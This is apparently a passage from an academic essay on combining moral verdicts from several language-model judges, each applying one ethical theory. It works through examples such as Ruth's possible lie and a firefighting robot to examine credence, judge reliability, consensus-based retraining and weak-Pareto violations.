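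A majority vote would overrule all 25 departures in both panels. This would correct every mistake in the panel of five copies, but in the panel of faithful judges it would remove every verdict that distinguishes one theory from another. Whether the vote helps or harms depends on what the theories imply about those 25 acts, and that cannot be calculated from the table.

A low correlation between judges' votes doesn't prove that a panel is reliable either. Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which a group of judges with a shared bias produced wrong majorities. As the share of these cases rose to 20%, the correlation among the panel's votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so its effective number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while its decisions became less reliable. To find out whether a model has failed to keep the theories distinct, researchers would have to measure each judge's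 errors against its own theory on cases where the theories disagree, then check whether the judges err in the same direction.

### Credence and reliability

Credence in a theory is separate from the reliability of its judge, which is how well a particular model's verdicts match what the theory implies. A person can have high credence in utilitarianism and still think that a certain model is very bad at applying it.

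The difference between a judge and the theory it represents matters when the judge performs badly. If an interpreter at a summit keeps mistranslating the Portuguese delegate, the organizers should find a better interpreter rather than reduce Portugal's vote. Suppose three theories have equal credence and a system halves the weight of the utilitarian judge because it is unreliable. Utilitarianism's share of the influence falls from 33% to 20%, and the other two theories rise to 40% each, although nobody has learned anything about which theory is correct. Theories that models explain poorly would lose influence for that reason alone.

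The system should account for a judge's reliability, since a judge that guesses adds noise to every decision. It is better to do this by correcting the score and keeping the credence fixed. Researchers could test the judge on cases where the utilitarian answer is known, measure its typical errors, and replace its raw score with their best estimate of what utilitarianism implies. Where they can't make a useful estimate, the system should report that it has no usable utilitarian verdict on the case.

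### How a third of the credence can have almost no effect

Suppose the rich acquaintance never gives money away, so Ruth can only lie to him or stay out of it. She gives the three theories equal credence, and for simplicity they share a scale. Each score below is how much better lying is than staying out.

A faithful utilitarian judge gives +87, the gain in well-being. The Kantian judge gives −50, and the virtue judge gives +14 because it rates abandoning the family as slightly worse than deceiving the lender. A softened utilitarian judge instead gives −12, with the explanation that the money would help the family but honesty usually serves everyone best.

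| Utilitarian judge | Utilitarian | Kantian | Virtue | Weighted sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | +87 | −50 | +14 | +17 | Lie |
| Softened | −12 | −50 | +14 | −16 | Stay out |
| Left out, with credence divided between the others | None | −50 | +14 | −18 | Stay out |

With the softened judge, a third of the credence moves the result by only 2 points. If *c* is the credence in utilitarianism, *u* is its judge's score and *o* is the average of the other two scores, then

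weighted sum = *o* + *c* × (*u* − *o*)

Credence in utilitarianism is multiplied by the distance between the utilitarian judge's score and the others' scores, so it has less effect as the scores get closer. With the faithful judge, any credence above about 17% is enough to recommend the lie. If the judge softened its score to +6, the credence would have to be more than 75%. If the score were −12, the recommendation would be for Ruth to stay out of it even at 100% credence.

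Dividing by the standard deviation, as Takeshita and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this. With two options, it gives every preference the same size, so it would restore a score of +6 to full strength but also turn the weak −12 into a full-strength preference for the wrong option. The opposite problem occurs in Szabo and colleagues' example of fanaticism, where enormous scores let a theory with 1% credence determine the outcome. A user therefore can't tell from a stated credence of one third how much influence a theory had.

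Softening can affect any theory. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, models with a deontological prompt gave decisions that conflicted with their own explanations 14% of the time, the highest rate of the ten prompts. The rate was below 6% with the utilitarian and virtue prompts. The deontological prompt's rules often included never harming innocents, but the models switched to judging by consequences when the stakes were high.

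Some of the apparent softening may come from refusals. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier comparison in which GPT-4o had given few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem. He found that the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals, and that all four models he tested gave mostly utilitarian answers to versions such as "Is it morally permissible...?" He studied the models' default answers rather than judges assigned to particular theories, but a system that records a refusal as a low score would make a theory look more cautious than its judge had reported.

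### Learning reliability from agreement

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined ratings from several models without deciding beforehand which were reliable. They used 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as the longer ETHICS items. The main group of models was Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model rated the narrator's behavior from 0 to 1 under five headings taken from the parts of ETHICS.

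The method assumes that every dilemma has a hidden label under each theory, either acceptable or unacceptable. Each model's ratings of acceptable acts cluster around one average, and its ratings of unacceptable acts cluster around another. Both clusters follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. The program starts with guesses for the averages (0.8 and 0.2) and the spreads, then alternates between two steps:

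1. It uses the current averages and spreads to calculate the probability that each act is acceptable, multiplying together the evidence from all the models.
2. It uses those probabilities to estimate each model's averages and spreads again.

The method stops when its estimates settle. A model has more influence if its average ratings for acceptable and unacceptable acts are far apart and its individual ratings stay close to those averages. GPT-4o mini's averages were 0.66 and 0.42, while Llama-2-13B's were only 0.53 and 0.40. If GPT-4o mini rates an act 0.7 and Llama rates it 0.3, the plain average is 0.5, but with the published estimates the method gives a probability of about 76% that the act is acceptable.

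Multiplying the evidence assumes that the models' errors are independent for a given hidden label. Counting GPT-4o mini's rating twice would raise the 76% to 96%, even though the second count adds no information. Shared errors can also distort the reliability estimates, because models that make the same mistakes appear to confirm one another. When Kohli tried a well-known older method of this type, it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%).

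Yuan and colleagues then retrained Llama-2-13B, the model that agreed least with the group's verdicts, to match them. They made new copies of the tokens in "deontology" and "utilitarianism" and trained the model's internal representations of those copies, along with a small output layer. Llama's agreement with the group's verdicts, measured by F1, rose from 38% to 59% on deontology and from 42% to 50% on utilitarianism.

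The method is good at removing noise. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model matched the group's verdicts better than any real model did on every theory, because its extreme ratings outweighed the others' moderate ones. Under their method, its F1 was only 42 to 56%, and the real models' scores hardly changed.

The aggregation method is much less suitable for preserving moral disagreement. It calculates a separate consensus for each theory, so Kantian verdicts don't directly outvote utilitarian ones. But if three models soften utilitarianism and a fourth applies it faithfully, the fourth looks faulty, and retraining would teach it to soften the theory too. Each model also gets one set of reliability estimates for all five theories, so a poor record on virtue ethics can reduce its influence on utilitarian questions.

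Yuan and colleagues say they value "coherence over correctness" because social dilemmas rarely have a right answer. They also say that a plausible minority view differs from a misunderstanding, but their procedure cannot separate the two because it detects misunderstanding by distance from the consensus. They treat successful retraining as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. Successful retraining shows that a model can learn the pattern, but a model could also learn a consistently softened utilitarianism.

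The prompt makes softening likely. It describes the model as representing "a wide range of people's thoughts" and requests the probability that the public would see the behavior as moral. The model also rates all five theories in the same answer. In the resulting group verdicts, the correlation was about 0.83 between justice and virtue and 0.55 between deontology and utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues think the lower figure reflects the known tension between those two theories, and they may be right. But the correlations could also arise because the theories agree about everyday quarrels, or because the model estimated public opinion each time instead of applying the five theories.

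A small comparison with people gives limited support. On 400 dilemmas, the group's verdicts matched those of crowdworkers 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. Agreement rose to 68% and 78% on the cases people found clearest. The crowdworkers weren't philosophers, so even a perfect match wouldn't have shown that the verdicts followed the theories.

Researchers who study human labelling also have to choose between correcting disagreement and preserving it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting silences minority views on subjective questions by treating them as noise. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that a model can learn individual people's patterns of moral labelling, which it couldn't do if their disagreements were random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement that comes from the item, the person or the occasion. The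 same distinctions would work for per-theory judges. A judge that dissents on one run and not the next is probably making mistakes, and averaging its answers would help. A judge that dissents every time might be biased or faithful to its theory, and somebody has to compare its verdict with the theory to find out which.

### When every theory prefers the option that loses

Some systems vary a theory's weight from one option to another. *Accounting for Context*, by Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, argues for doing this when circumstances make a theory's evaluation of a particular act less reliable. Their credences measure social support, so adjusting them doesn't mean changing one's mind about which theory is true. But the adjusted credence combines support and reliability in a single number.

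In their example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital during a blockade. The left room has scarce insulin, and the right room has an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and two-level utilitarianism has 0.4. Two-level utilitarianism follows rules that usually do good and calculates consequences only where no rule applies. The left room scores higher under both theories.

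The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever applying it requires calculating consequences. Two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule for the right room, to save lives wherever possible, so its credence there is not reduced. They then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1. The left room's 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.6 and 0.4 again, and the right room's 0.06 and 0.4 become 0.13 and 0.87.

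| | Left room: credence × score | Right room: credence × score |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| Weighted sum | 2.20 | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories prefer the left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same violation can occur under any combining rule that responds enough to credences, such as MEC, if the context can adjust the credences for each option freely.

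They explain the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. Suppose an easy university department accepts 9 of 10 women and 72 of 90 men, and a hard one accepts 27 of 90 women and 2 of 10 men. Each department accepts women at a higher rate, but together they accept 36% of the women and 74% of the men, because most women applied to the hard department and most men to the easy one. In the robot's case, most of the left room's weight comes from the theory that gives low scores, while nearly all of the right room's weight comes from the theory that gives high scores.

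Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a problem, because they think context should affect how much each evaluation counts. The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. Both theories' evaluations of the left room are equally unreliable, so the two factors of 0.1 cancel when the credences are rescaled, and the result doesn't reflect the unreliability it was supposed to include.

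The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, it still favors the left room by one point, and neither theory's recommendation changes. But the weighted sums become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, so the robot now goes left instead of right.

A system that weights each judge by its confidence about each option could also recommend lying when all five judges prefer asking openly, if the judges who score generously were more confident about the lie. Giving each judge one weight for all the options prevents this. If every judge scores A above B, every term in the sum Σ weight × (score of A − score of B) is positive, so A must beat B. The fusion method that Dubey and colleagues used meets this condition because it assigns each judge a single weight in each situation.

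Designers could test for such reversals by looking for cases where the system disagrees with unanimous judges. But if the judges all gave the same scores, the system would pass that test whatever the weights, because averaging identical scores doesn't change them.
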